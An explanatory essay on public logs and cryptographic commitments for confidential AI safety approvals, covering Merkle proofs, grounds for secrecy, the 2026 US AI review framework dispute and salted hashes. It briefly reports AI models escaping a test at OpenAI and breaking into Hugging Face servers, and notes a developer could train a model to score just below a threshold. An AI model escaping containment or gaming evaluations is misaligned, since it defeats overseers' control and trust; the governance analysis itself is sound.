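# Accountability logs for approvals whose contents must stay confidential

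## Public logs of approvals and what outsiders use them for

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can change or remove without detection. Such logs let people check on bodies whose signatures they have to rely on. The best known, Certificate Transparency, lists the certificates that web browsers use to recognise websites, and anyone can search it for improperly issued certificates. This approach is harder to apply when an approval concerns a document that the public may not read because it is classified or would show readers how to cause harm.

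In a hypothetical case, a company has built an AI model for biology research that may run only once a public authority has signed a safety specification for it. A safety specification states precisely what an AI system must or must not do, so that others can check the system against it. This one lists 5,000 items that the model must never help anyone with. The authority cannot publish the list because it is hazard-revealing, meaning that it would help a reader cause the harm it exists to prevent. But outsiders still have reason to want a record of what the authority signs, because the authority might be lenient with a company it favours or secretly replace the list after an accident.

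### The proposal behind the case

The case simplifies a proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) for AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. One of the paper's eight examples is an AI system that screens requests for nucleic acid synthesis, which is close to the biology case. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) adds a way to enforce compliance. Software would carry a proof that it complies, and chips would run only software that had one. Such proofs may be very hard to find, but they are easy to check (one proof checker the paper cites is 300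 lines of Python). The paper compares this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug, except that here the hardware would enforce the requirement.

Somebody still has to decide which specification a proof must meet, and the chip has to be able to verify that decision, most obviously by checking a signature. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents through signed chip licences, concludes that whoever holds the signing key the hardware trusts is the governing authority. The key holder might be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of representatives, a set number of whom must agree.

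No such authority appears to exist as of December 2026, and much of the hardware it would need is not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which grew out of a concept of Dalrymple's, proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that could require an unexpired licence before a chip performs certain computations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms of this general kind by readiness. In his assessment, chips that depend on a regulator's licence still need research and development before they could withstand a hostile state, and schemes that require several parties to sign before a training run starts have no prototype. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that run only individually approved workloads are two to five years away, and adds that an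 approver may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Political support has also weakened. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In May 2026 its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that the programme had shifted its effort towards making society more resilient.

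The closest government equivalent is a US process that concerns hacking rather than biology. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that licensing arrived anyway that month, when the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De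 Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An authority that applies secret criteria to AI models is therefore plausible, although this one does not sign approvals for a chip to check.

### Signatures, hashes and trees

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given document, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual standard of security, which is that someone who has collected signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If the biology specification bears the authority's signature, the authority either approved exactly that text or lost control of its key. The signature doesn't show how many other specifications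 the same key has signed. To find that out, outsiders need a list of signed specifications and some assurance that the list won't be altered.

Hash functions provide this assurance. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one of the 5,000 items gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

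A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose the log holds eight approvals, with the biology specification third. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbours together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                    root
               /            \
           e                    f
         /   \                /   \
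       a       b            c       d
      / \     / \          / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4      h5   h6 h7   h8
```

If H(x, y) is the hash of x and y together, then a = H(h1, h2), e = H(a, b), and the root is H(e, f). The operator signs the root and publishes it, along with the number of entries.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular document is in the log. A reader who holds a copy of the third entry asks the operator for a proof and receives the hashes h4, a and f. She computes h3 from her own copy, then b = H(h3, h4), then e = H(a, b), and then H(e, f), which should equal the published root. If it does, her document is in the tree, because an operator who had left it out could reach the same root only by finding two inputs with the same hash. She does not need to download the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang,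 2026) describes a log of this type built for the actions of AI agents and reports proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A proof in a log of a million entries would take 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log contains the shorter one unchanged. It is the main tool of an auditor, an outside party that checks the log's structure without reading what the entries contain. Say the log had six entries last month and the auditor kept the root from that time. With six entries, c had no neighbour to pair with, so the old root was H(e, c). The operator now sends e, c and d, and the auditor makes two calculations:

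- H(e, c) must equal the old root.
- H(e, H(c, d)) must equal the new root.

The same e and c go into both, so the first six entries are the same in both trees and in the same order. Had the operator replaced the third entry in the meantime, b would have changed and e with it. The old e would then pass the first check and fail the second, and the new e would do the reverse. (All of this assumes that everyone has the same root, since a dishonest operator can show different logs to different readers.)

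### The step that needs a reader

Both proofs concern the list, so a bad approval passes them as easily as a good one. Certificate Transparency, for example, logs certificates, which are signed statements from a certification authority that a certain public key belongs to a certain website. If the authority signs a false one, whoever holds that key can impersonate the site. The false certificate still has a valid signature and, once logged, a valid inclusion proof. Somebody has to read the entry and recognize that it is wrong. This is typically the company that runs the website, which finds a certificate in its own name that it never requested.

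In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say the system is meant to let anyone audit certification authorities and notice suspect certificates. A 2021 IETF draft of the same document says that people who believe a certificate is wrong can "take action as they see fit". Outsiders can also check the log operator, because anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log. Because the logs are public, they also expose hostnames that some organisations would rather keep private.

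In an open log of safety specifications, a biologist could download an entry, go through its 5,000 items, notice that an important one was missing and raise the alarm. If the authority instead logs a commitment, a short string that fixes a document without revealing it, auditors can still verify the log's tree exactly as before. But the biologist sees only the string and some metadata, such as the date, the signer and the number of other entries. She can't tell a complete list from an empty one, so she can no longer catch a bad approval.

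Keeping a specification confidential weakens the case for the proposal itself. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it an important benefit that outside observers and regulators can audit and discuss a concrete specification, and they hold that democratic oversight is impossible where important AI systems are specified by procedures kept secret from the public. A formal proof does not make up for the lack of outside review, because it shows only that the model obeys the specification. If the specification leaves out an item, a model that helps people with that item still obeys it. Ammann observes that as machines take over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so these are the parts that people most need to audit. In the biology case, hardly anyone may open the specification. She also says that work remains to be done on proof certificates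 that third parties can check without seeing sensitive information.

### Five questions for an authority

A log can still be useful when outsiders cannot read the approvals it records. However, it becomes more important to specify what an outsider hopes to learn, because a technique that answers one of the questions below may not help with another.

1. Was every approval logged? Suppose the authority signs a second specification for a favoured company, with 300 items missing, and keeps it out of the log. The chip checks only the signature, so the model runs. Inclusion proofs do not expose this, since a person has to know of an approval before asking whether it is there. Certificate Transparency's answer is refusal. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject any certificate that is not in a log, which in effect forces certification authorities to log everything they issue.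 A chip could likewise insist on an inclusion proof as well as a signature.

2. Was a record altered? The model helps someone with a dangerous item that was never on the list. The authority adds the item, backdates the file and maintains that it was there from the start.

3. Does the approval obey the published rules? Rules can be public even where the list is not. They might provide that an approval lapses after a year and that no new version of the list may be shorter than the last. At the company's request, the authority drops 40 items. Anyone who could lay the two versions side by side would see it at once, and an outsider with two sealed entries sees two strings of the same length.

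4. Is it safe? A specification can satisfy every published rule and still be a bad one. Here the authority's own scientists warn that the list omits something serious, and the authority signs anyway so that the company can keep its launch date. Counting items will not reveal this. It takes a person, or perhaps a machine, that knows the subject and has read the list, and even then experts may disagree about what belongs on it.

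5. Can anyone act on a bad answer? An auditor shows that the authority altered a record, and the authority leaves the approval in force. On the web, browser makers can stop trusting a certification authority that misbehaves. With licensed chips the lever would be the licence: Ansari describes one design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. But renewing or withholding a licence takes the signing key, and the authority at fault is the one holding it. Proposals to spread that power over several independent jurisdictions exist, according to Ansari, only as concepts that nobody has yet designed in detail.

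## Why some AI safety rules are kept secret

An authority might withhold a safety specification because the law classifies it, because readers could use it to cause harm, or because a company would lose business if competitors saw it. All three reasons can apply to one document, but they differ in who decides, who may read the document, and whether the need for secrecy ever ends.

### Three grounds for secrecy

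Classification is a legal status. In the United States, an official with the power to classify decides that disclosure could damage national security and marks the document as classified. Readers then need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see that particular document. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, the official must set a date or event that ends the classification, normally within 25 years, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify a document to hide a mistake or a breach of the law.

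Nuclear weapons data follows a harsher rule. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes such data secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official decision, even if that person is a student working from public sources. In 1979 the government relied on the act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but objected to concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article came out. A specification listing the nuclear design questions that a model must refuse could fall under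 the same act, whoever wrote it.

Deciding whether information endangers the public takes judgement, and often nobody in particular is responsible for the decision. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his categories fit the biology list. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts matter, so even if all 5,000 items were in textbooks, the list would save a reader the work of finding them.

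Whoever holds hazardous information usually decides who else may see it. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board could only advise, and it changed its mind three months later, so both papers appeared in full in 2012. Some information stays hazardous longer than other information. Details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once people have installed the patch, but details of a toxin remain dangerous. Secrecy can also become pointless because the information is available elsewhere. Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information still makes sense if ordinary people have AI models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

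A company decides for itself what to keep secret for commercial reasons. US law protects a trade secret for as long as its secrecy gives it value and the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Employees, contractors and regulators may read it under a duty of confidentiality. The need for secrecy ends when a competitor works out the secret or the product becomes obsolete, which in AI may take only a year or two. Protecting trade secrets is one reason developers give for redacting their safety reports. In the biology case, it might justify withholding a description of the company's filter, but it would hardly justify withholding the 5,000 items, which the company did not invent.

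### Which specifications need secrecy

Many specifications can be public, such as a rule that an insulin pump never deliver more than a certain dose in an hour, or that an AI agent never send data outside a test network. An attacker learns nothing useful from either rule, and publishing it does not affect whether the system obeys it.

Publishing a rule's exact threshold can show people how to evade it. Suppose a DNA supplier must refuse any order in which a stretch of 200 bases matches a dangerous pathogen. A buyer who knows the number can order shorter pieces and join them. Governments still publish such numbers. Under a 2024 US framework, suppliers were to screen stretches of 200 bases, and stretches of 50 by October 2026. Publication shows the gap to malicious buyers, but also to critics who can press for a stricter rule.

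An attacker can learn from a blocklist which items are dangerous, and also which dangerous items the authority forgot, since the model will help with those. But an attacker learns little from a list of well-known dangers. The US government publishes its list of "select agents", which includes Ebola virus and ricin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has public schedules of nerve agents and their ingredients. If the 5,000 items all came from such lists, the authority would have little reason to hide them. The case for secrecy depends on items that an attacker would not think of, such as an obscure precursor or a mutation that helps a virus spread.

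Anyone who can use the model can test whether a substance is on the secret list by asking about it and seeing whether the model refuses. If the 5,000 listed items are scattered among 10 million known compounds, random guessing finds one in about every 2,000 questions. If the attacker knows that they all belong to a family of 50,000 compounds, finding one takes about ten questions. The authority could instead require the model to refuse questions about the whole family. Refusals would then no longer reveal which compounds are on the list, and the authority could publish the rule in full because it would not mention individual items. However, the model would also refuse to answer researchers with a legitimate interest in the 45,000 harmless compounds.

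### A public rule with a secret annex

If the authority wants to keep the narrower list, it can still publish most of the specification. Call the list annex A, and let M(x) be the model's answer to a request x. The public rule could then be:

> For every request x and every item a in A, M(x) does not help anyone make or use a.

Only the list of items the model must not help with has to stay secret. The authority can publish its definition of help, for instance whether the model may name a supplier or summarise a published paper. Experts may disagree about this definition as much as about the items. The authority can also publish the criteria for adding an item, the names of the reviewers, the date when the approval lapses, and the rule that no new version of the list may be shorter than the last.

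The weakness is that the rule can be true of any annex, even an empty one, which every model would obey. Outsiders who read only the public half know what kind of promise the authority has approved, but not how much it covers. The authority may also be tempted to move awkward provisions into the annex along with the dangerous ones. A similar worry about excessive secrecy arose in Certificate Transparency when organisations wanted to redact hostnames from logged certificates. A sensible limit would be to allow items in the annex but no rules.

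### Whether a safeguard should survive publication

A well-known argument against relying on secrecy at all comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause its users no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except a short key. Many people have to know how a system works, so the design will probably leak, and replacing it is much slower than replacing a key. A public design also gets more scrutiny. By this reasoning, a safety specification that works only as long as nobody has read it is already broken, and the authority should fix it.

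The usual argument for secrecy is that a list of dangers is itself dangerous. If the biology list leaked, the model would still refuse to help with all 5,000 items, so the safeguard would keep working after publication, as Kerckhoffs required. The harm would come from somebody taking the list to a laboratory or to a model without safeguards. The authority could replace a leaked key, but issuing a new list would not repair the damage, because the old items would be as dangerous as before.

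This reply is a convincing reason to keep the listed items themselves secret. It is much weaker for a threshold, because publishing a threshold does harm only if the safeguard is weak just below it. It does not justify keeping the procedures around the list secret, since nobody can make a toxin from knowing, for example, how long an approval lasts.

### The US review framework of 2026

The dispute over Executive Order 14409 is about where to draw this line. The text in the Federal Register applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Going by that text, officials could have published the rules of the voluntary framework, through which developers give the government early access to their models and help it choose the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its general release.

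Officials had 60 days to write the framework, but the government was making decisions about individual models before that deadline. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the directive that took its two models offline, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Access to one of them, Claude Mythos 5, was at first restored only to trusted partners whom the government did not name.

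On August 3 a White House official said that the framework had been finished by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Sources told Axios the next day that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details.

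Some of the contents leaked. People briefed on the framework described a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), but there was no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Judging by these accounts, the framework is a set of review rules for which developers show which models to the government, when, and on what terms. It does not appear to formally specify a property of a model's behaviour that a verifier could prove. The administration was therefore withholding the kind of text that is normally easiest to publish.

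On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-partisan US nonprofit, sent requests to four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The group asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, who took part and on what terms, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. After three weeks, it had received no records and sued.

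The first release, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, posted pictures of some of the pages, which were almost entirely greyed out. He could learn little except that two senior science officials had taken part in the conversation. On September 15 the parties told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of record.

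The government gave its main answer on October 30, in a letter and an index that Protect Democracy has posted. The Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld every page despite the agreement in September and said it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter and index, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

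| Withheld records | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and the office invoked it because the names of the trusted partners came from the labs' customer lists. Exemption 5 covers internal government advice, including the president's communications with advisers. Officials' wish to deliberate in private is a further motive for secrecy, and it has little to do with hazard or commerce.

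The use of Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what the official reportedly said in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, has explained. Either the official was wrong or somebody later classified all or part of the framework. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. No court appears to have ruled on the withholdings as of early December 2026.

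### What outsiders can learn from a Vaughn index

The October index is a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*. In that case, the D.C. Circuit required agencies to list what they withhold and justify each item under a particular exemption, because a person who has not seen a document can hardly argue that an agency is wrong to withhold it. The resulting index looks much like a log of sealed entries, with metadata in place of contents.

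Outsiders can learn a lot from this index. The messages about trusted partners start on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The office identified the draft executive order as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The index contains no separate legal opinion and no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although those terms were one of the four categories. Bot Mutiny also points out that one page number appears under two entries.

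But the agency writes the index, so a requester cannot tell whether a description is accurate or whether a record is missing. In its original request, Protect Democracy (2026) tried to address this by asking how much of each document was secret and how the secret material was spread through it. The answer would help show whether a seven-page framework contains one sensitive paragraph or is sensitive throughout.

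A judge can go further, since the act puts the burden of proof on the agency and allows the judge to read the records in private. The judge usually starts with sworn statements. In one such statement for the FBI, Napier (2026) justified the bureau's withholdings and described additional searches the court had ordered, including the offices searched and the dates covered. A judge who is not satisfied can demand a more detailed index or order the agency to release any part of the records it can reasonably separate. However, courts give considerable weight to an agency's sworn account of a risk to national security and often decide without reading the documents.

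Some of the grounds for withholding the framework look weaker than others. Exemption 5 protects memorandums and letters within or between agencies, as the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2021) explained when it released some records of an AI commission in part, but three companies had commented on a draft of this framework. A 2013 ruling also provides a precedent for releasing presidential policy. A judge in Washington privately read an unclassified directive on foreign aid, ruled that the president's privilege did not cover a policy circulated so widely in the government, and criticised the idea of "secret law". But if the judge in the present case finds that the framework is properly classified, Exemption 1 alone is enough to withhold it. Either way, the ruling will settle only whether the government may withhold the framework, not whether the framework is any good.

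### The arguments over withholding it

A columnist at Semafor defended some of the secrecy. He argued that the review's real value is giving the government a head start on new capabilities for cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubted that there was much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. There are other reasons for secrecy. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a list of trusted partners would show thieves which networks hold an unreleased model. These are good reasons to protect the benchmarks, the threshold and perhaps the partners' names, but they are less persuasive for general procedures that officials have already discussed with the industry.

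Most of the critics accept that some secrecy is necessary. More than two dozen groups from the left and right signed a letter calling for publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In the letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold portions, but insist on seeing the standards, requirements and structure. Protect Democracy argues that courts cannot review actions they cannot identify, and that the public cannot tell whether officials are favouring certain companies. The secrecy may also hurt the programme, since firms that officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about it (Semafor, 2026, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

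Protect Democracy also points to an incident in July, when AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. But the evaluators cannot find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

The critics have the better case on the framework itself, because publishing a version with the sensitive passages removed would address most of the security concerns. The secrecy of the benchmarks is harder to resolve. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", quoted in AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. Publishing the framework would not meet that objection, since the benchmarks would stay secret.

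### When officials will not say whether a record exists

A Vaughn index reveals that records exist, but sometimes their existence is itself secret. In 1975 a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the D.C. Circuit allowed for such answers, now known as Glomar responses, but required the agency to explain its reasons in public as fully as it could. The judge could then examine further details in private. In *Schaerr v. Department of Justice* (2023) the same court held that agencies need not search for records before giving a Glomar response, so the judge may never learn whether any exist.

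An agency can no longer give a Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, once the government has officially acknowledged what the agency wants to hide. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes in public. The White House could hardly have given a Glomar response about the 2026 framework after announcing that it was complete.

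A Glomar response works only if the agency gives the same answer whether or not it has the records. If it admitted to having none whenever that was true, a refusal to answer would reveal that records exist. A public log creates a similar problem because it can reveal that an approval exists even when the contents are sealed. Suppose an intelligence agency secretly builds its own biology model and the authority signs a specification for it. A sealed entry would hide the text, but a foreign government watching the log could still see when the new approval was added. If the authority leaves the entry out, a chip that requires an inclusion proof will not run the model. Removing that requirement would also let through approvals hidden as a favour to a company. The authority could instead add entries on a fixed schedule and fill the empty slots with dummies. This would hide the new approval, but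 outsiders would no longer know how many approvals were real.

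## What a logged hash proves about a document nobody may read

An authority that may not publish a document can still publish its hash. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the hash to the text, and if the authority later produces the document, anyone can hash it and check whether the two hashes match. But a hash alone hides the text less well than it appears to, so cryptographers use a commitment scheme, which adds a random value.

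### Hiding and binding

A commitment scheme has two steps:

- Commit: the authority picks a random value r, computes C = Commit(m, r) from the document m, and publishes C. It keeps m and r to itself.
- Open: the authority reveals m and r. Anyone can recompute Commit(m, r) and should accept the document only if the result equals C.

*Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares this to handing over a locked box and keeping the key. The scheme is hiding if a reader can learn nothing about the document m from C, which keeps the secret from outsiders. It is binding if the authority cannot find a different document that also fits C, which protects outsiders against a later substitution.

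A bare hash is binding, since nobody knows how to find a second file that matches it. But it is not hiding, because anyone who can guess the document can confirm the guess by hashing it.

### Guessing what a hash contains

Suppose the authority publishes all of a rule except a ten-digit threshold, and logs the SHA-256 hash of the complete text. An attacker can fill the gap with each of the ten billion possible numbers, from 0000000000 to 9999999999, and hash each version until one matches the logged hash. Hardware that computes ten billion hashes a second will find the threshold within a second, and such hardware is easy to buy. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that a gaming graphics card computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, and that the slowest of the three chips tested computed 15.1 billion.

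Those speeds are for short inputs. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, and a seven-page text has about 300 of them. Even if the attacker had to process every block again for each guess, the gaming card would need only about two minutes.

Companies have wrongly treated hashed personal data as anonymous. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that hashing a Social Security number does not make it anonymous, since a computer can try all the possible numbers in seconds. It had earlier alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

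Nobody could guess all 5,000 items on the biology list at once. But someone who had last year's list and knew that the authority had since added one compound could try each of 10 million known compounds in about a second.

The remedy is to hash the document m together with a random 256-bit value r, so that C = H(r, m). To test a guess at the threshold, an attacker must then also guess r, which has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Trying them all at ten billion a second would take about 10^67 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The authority must choose a new r for every entry, because opening an entry reveals its r, and attackers could use it to guess the contents of any other entry that shared it.

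This extra secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to verify a leaked document. If the log held bare hashes, a journalist who received a leaked specification could check it against the log and show that it was genuine. With a salted commitment, which is a hash with a random value r mixed in, the journalist also needs r from the leaker.

### Hashes of unpublished security flaws

Anthropic already keeps a public ledger of hashes for hazardous documents. Its Claude models find flaws in widely used software, and publishing the details before a repair would help attackers. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of reports they could not yet release. They promised to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainers. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the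 ledger had 7,349 entries, and the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of repairs for 629.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the project's name, a description of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it and a hash of the demonstration code. The list does not mention a random value. The reports are probably safe only because they are long and detailed, so an outsider could hardly guess one word for word. A short or formulaic document would not be safe, because an outsider could guess its text and check the guess against the hash.

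Some proposals for AI records have the same gap. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) proves that the records are binding, meaning that nobody can make one record fit two different events. But the algorithm hashes each field separately and adds no random value, so a field with few possible values, such as the model version, would be easy to guess from its hash.

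### Pedersen commitments

A salted hash might still fail if someone discovered a weakness in the hash function. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, gave a commitment whose secrecy does not depend on any such assumption:

```
C = g^m h^r
```

Here m and r are whole numbers smaller than a large prime q, and g and h are public numbers. All multiplication is modulo another prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. The system's designers choose g and h so that their powers take exactly q different values. Nobody may know the exponent x for which h = g^x. Finding x is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough.

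A toy version with p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3 shows why the commitment hides its contents. To commit to the number 5 with the random value 4, the authority computes 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. But 2^6 × 3^8 = 419,904 also leaves a remainder of 16, so the commitment could contain 6 instead. Each of the 11 possible numbers has exactly one random value that produces 16. A reader who sees 16 therefore learns nothing about the number, even with unlimited computing power, a property cryptographers call perfect hiding.

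The authority could cheat by claiming that it had committed to 6 with the random value 8. In the toy version it can find that 8 by trial and error. With large primes it cannot, because anyone who has two openings of the same commitment, (m, r) and (m', r'), can calculate x:

```
x = (m - m') / (r' - r)   modulo q
```

In the toy version this gives x = 8, and 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3, which is h. Finding a second opening is therefore at least as hard as the discrete logarithm problem. But an authority that picked x first and computed h from it could open every commitment to any value. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them jointly by a coin-flipping procedure.

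A seven-page document, treated as a number, is far larger than q, so the authority would hash it first and commit to the hash. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), a design for logging sealed court orders, notes that combining the two kinds of commitment gives one that is both short and perfectly hiding.

### Choosing a scheme for a fifty-year secret

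No scheme of this kind can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, and Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof. If C is perfectly hiding, every other document m' must have some random value r' that produces the same C. Otherwise, a reader with unlimited time could try every r', find that none worked, and rule m' out. But if such an r' exists, an authority with unlimited time could find it and open C as m', so C is not perfectly binding. At least one of the two properties must therefore depend on limits to someone's computing power.

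A commitment to a state secret that has to last fifty years should have perfect hiding rather than perfect binding. A foreign intelligence service can copy C from the log today and attack it until 2076, and if it succeeds, nobody can make the document secret again. The authority, by contrast, gains from breaking the binding only if it does so before it opens the entry. Frankle and colleagues also favour unconditional secrecy where a breach could be catastrophic, as in national security. They expect it might also persuade cautious officials to consider a log at all.

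A large quantum computer would complicate the choice because it could solve the discrete logarithm problem. Pedersen commitments would still hide their contents, but an authority with such a computer could open an old commitment as any text it liked. That is a serious defect in an entry due to be opened in 2076. To prevent this, the authority could log a second commitment, under a newer scheme, to the document and its original random value while x still cannot be computed. When it opened the entry, the document would have to match both commitments.

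Salted hashes resist quantum attacks better. The best known quantum search needs roughly the square root of the usual number of tries, which is still 2^128 for a 256-bit random value. No known quantum attack makes it practical to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The authority could also lengthen the random value r to 512 bits. If the hash function behaves like a random one, almost any document would then fit almost any hash C, so the hiding would be very close to perfect. This seems the better choice for most fifty-year secrets because it is simple and does not depend on discrete logarithms.

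### A framework logged on the day of its adoption

Suppose an authority adopts a seven-page framework on July 31 and refuses to publish it. The same day, it signs and logs a salted hash of the document, and outside parties record the log's root hash that evening. A year later, someone sues to obtain the document.

Outsiders could then prove several things:

- Even before any opening, they could show that the authority's key had signed a commitment to something by July 31. If the authority's index of withheld records had nothing from around that date, the requester could ask why.
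- Once the judge ordered the authority to release the file and r, they could show that the seven pages existed in exactly this form by July 31.
- They could also show that nobody had rewritten the pages afterwards, for instance following an embarrassing incident in September.

A judge who read the document in private could hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. If the hashes matched, outsiders would have her word that the authority had given her the logged text and not an edited version, but they would still know nothing about its contents.

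A single commitment is less useful if the judge releases only part of the document, because checking it requires the whole file. The authority could instead commit to each paragraph separately and combine the commitments in a Merkle tree. If it then released 40 paragraphs and withheld three, readers could verify the 40 and see that three were missing. Each paragraph's commitment needs its own random value because short passages are easy to guess.

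The check also depends on the exact bytes of the file. The same words saved in another format have a different hash, so an evasive authority could blame a mismatch on formatting. The authority should therefore keep the original file or set a standard format in advance. Anthropic specifies the order of the fields, the spacing and the character encoding for its ledger.

Outsiders still could not prove when officials wrote the framework, because the entry sets only a latest possible date. Even that date has to come from the log or its witnesses. Anthropic cautions that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. Outsiders also could not tell from the entry whether officials had followed the framework or had a lawful reason to keep it secret.

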